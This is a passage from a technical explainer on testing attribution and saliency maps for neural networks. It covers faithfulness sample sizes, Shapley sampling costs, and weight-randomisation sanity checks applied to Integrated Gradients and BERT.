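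The test also needs enough images. Faithfulness correlation had a typical standard deviation of 0.23 across images. If the scores were independent, each method would need about 170 images for a true difference of 0.05 between two methods to equal two standard errors. Scoring both methods on the same images usually reduces this number.

Sampled Shapley values handle redundant evidence better than single deletions, but they require much more computation. Nishankar and colleagues used 64 random orders per image, or about 3,200 runs of the network for an image with 50 regions. Shapley values also depend on the replacement value, so they don't avoid missingness bias.

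### Randomising the weights

The last test checks whether the map depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't explain the effect of the replaced weights.

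In the small unit, changing the normalisation layer's scale from −1 to 1 reverses the effect of both inputs. The identity rule's scores change from −1.762 and 0.881 to 1.964 and −0.982. The third treatment still assigns the whole score, now 3.928, to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Its map does not take the scale into account because the treatment skips the layer.

A method can fail this test on a deep network even if it skips no layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found this fault in many modified backward methods. Rules that use only positive weights mix the scores a little more at each layer. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its score straight down and one third to the other side. If the explanation for "cat" starts with all of its score on the left, the left side has 67% after one layer, 56% after two and 50.6% after four. The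 explanation for "dog", which starts on the right, ends with 49.4% on the left. The two maps are then nearly identical, and randomising the layers above would barely change either. Negative weights can prevent this by letting contributions cancel.

The test is harder to interpret for methods that multiply by the input. With a black baseline, IG's scores for black pixels stay at zero when the weights are randomised, so the map still shows the outline of the picture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured this effect in an Inception image classifier by comparing IG with a version that doesn't multiply by the difference between input and baseline. They drew ten sets of random weights for each stage. After randomisation, maps from the version without the multiplication scored about half as high as those from ordinary IG on a similarity index that responds to visible structure.

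The result also depends on the similarity measure. In the same experiment, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell close to zero for both versions of IG as soon as the last layer was randomised. Ordinary IG therefore seems insensitive to the weights when judged by the structural index, but it passes the test at the first step when judged by rank correlation.

The problem largely disappeared with text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of short reviews, and both versions of IG gave very different scores after randomisation. They attribute this to summing the scores over all the numbers that represent a word, which mostly cancels out the input's own pattern. They advise users to look at maps both with and without the multiplication.

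*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) argues against using the test to rank methods. Pure noise scores extremely well, because noisy maps differ from each other even when the network is unchanged. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact, so some similarity between the maps before and after is legitimate. If two hidden units have activations of 10 and 1, and their outgoing weights are random draws from the same normal distribution, the first unit still contributes more in about 94% of draws. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting whatever activates the first unit.

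I think this objection is right about ranking, but it doesn't justify relying on a method whose map stays the same when the randomised layers reverse the effect of every input. Gevaert and colleagues likewise treat randomisation as a pass-or-fail check and exclude it from their comparison of methods. To tell noise from a real response to the weights, the user can first explain the unchanged network twice, with slightly different inputs or random seeds. The maps should differ much less between those two runs than they do after randomisation.
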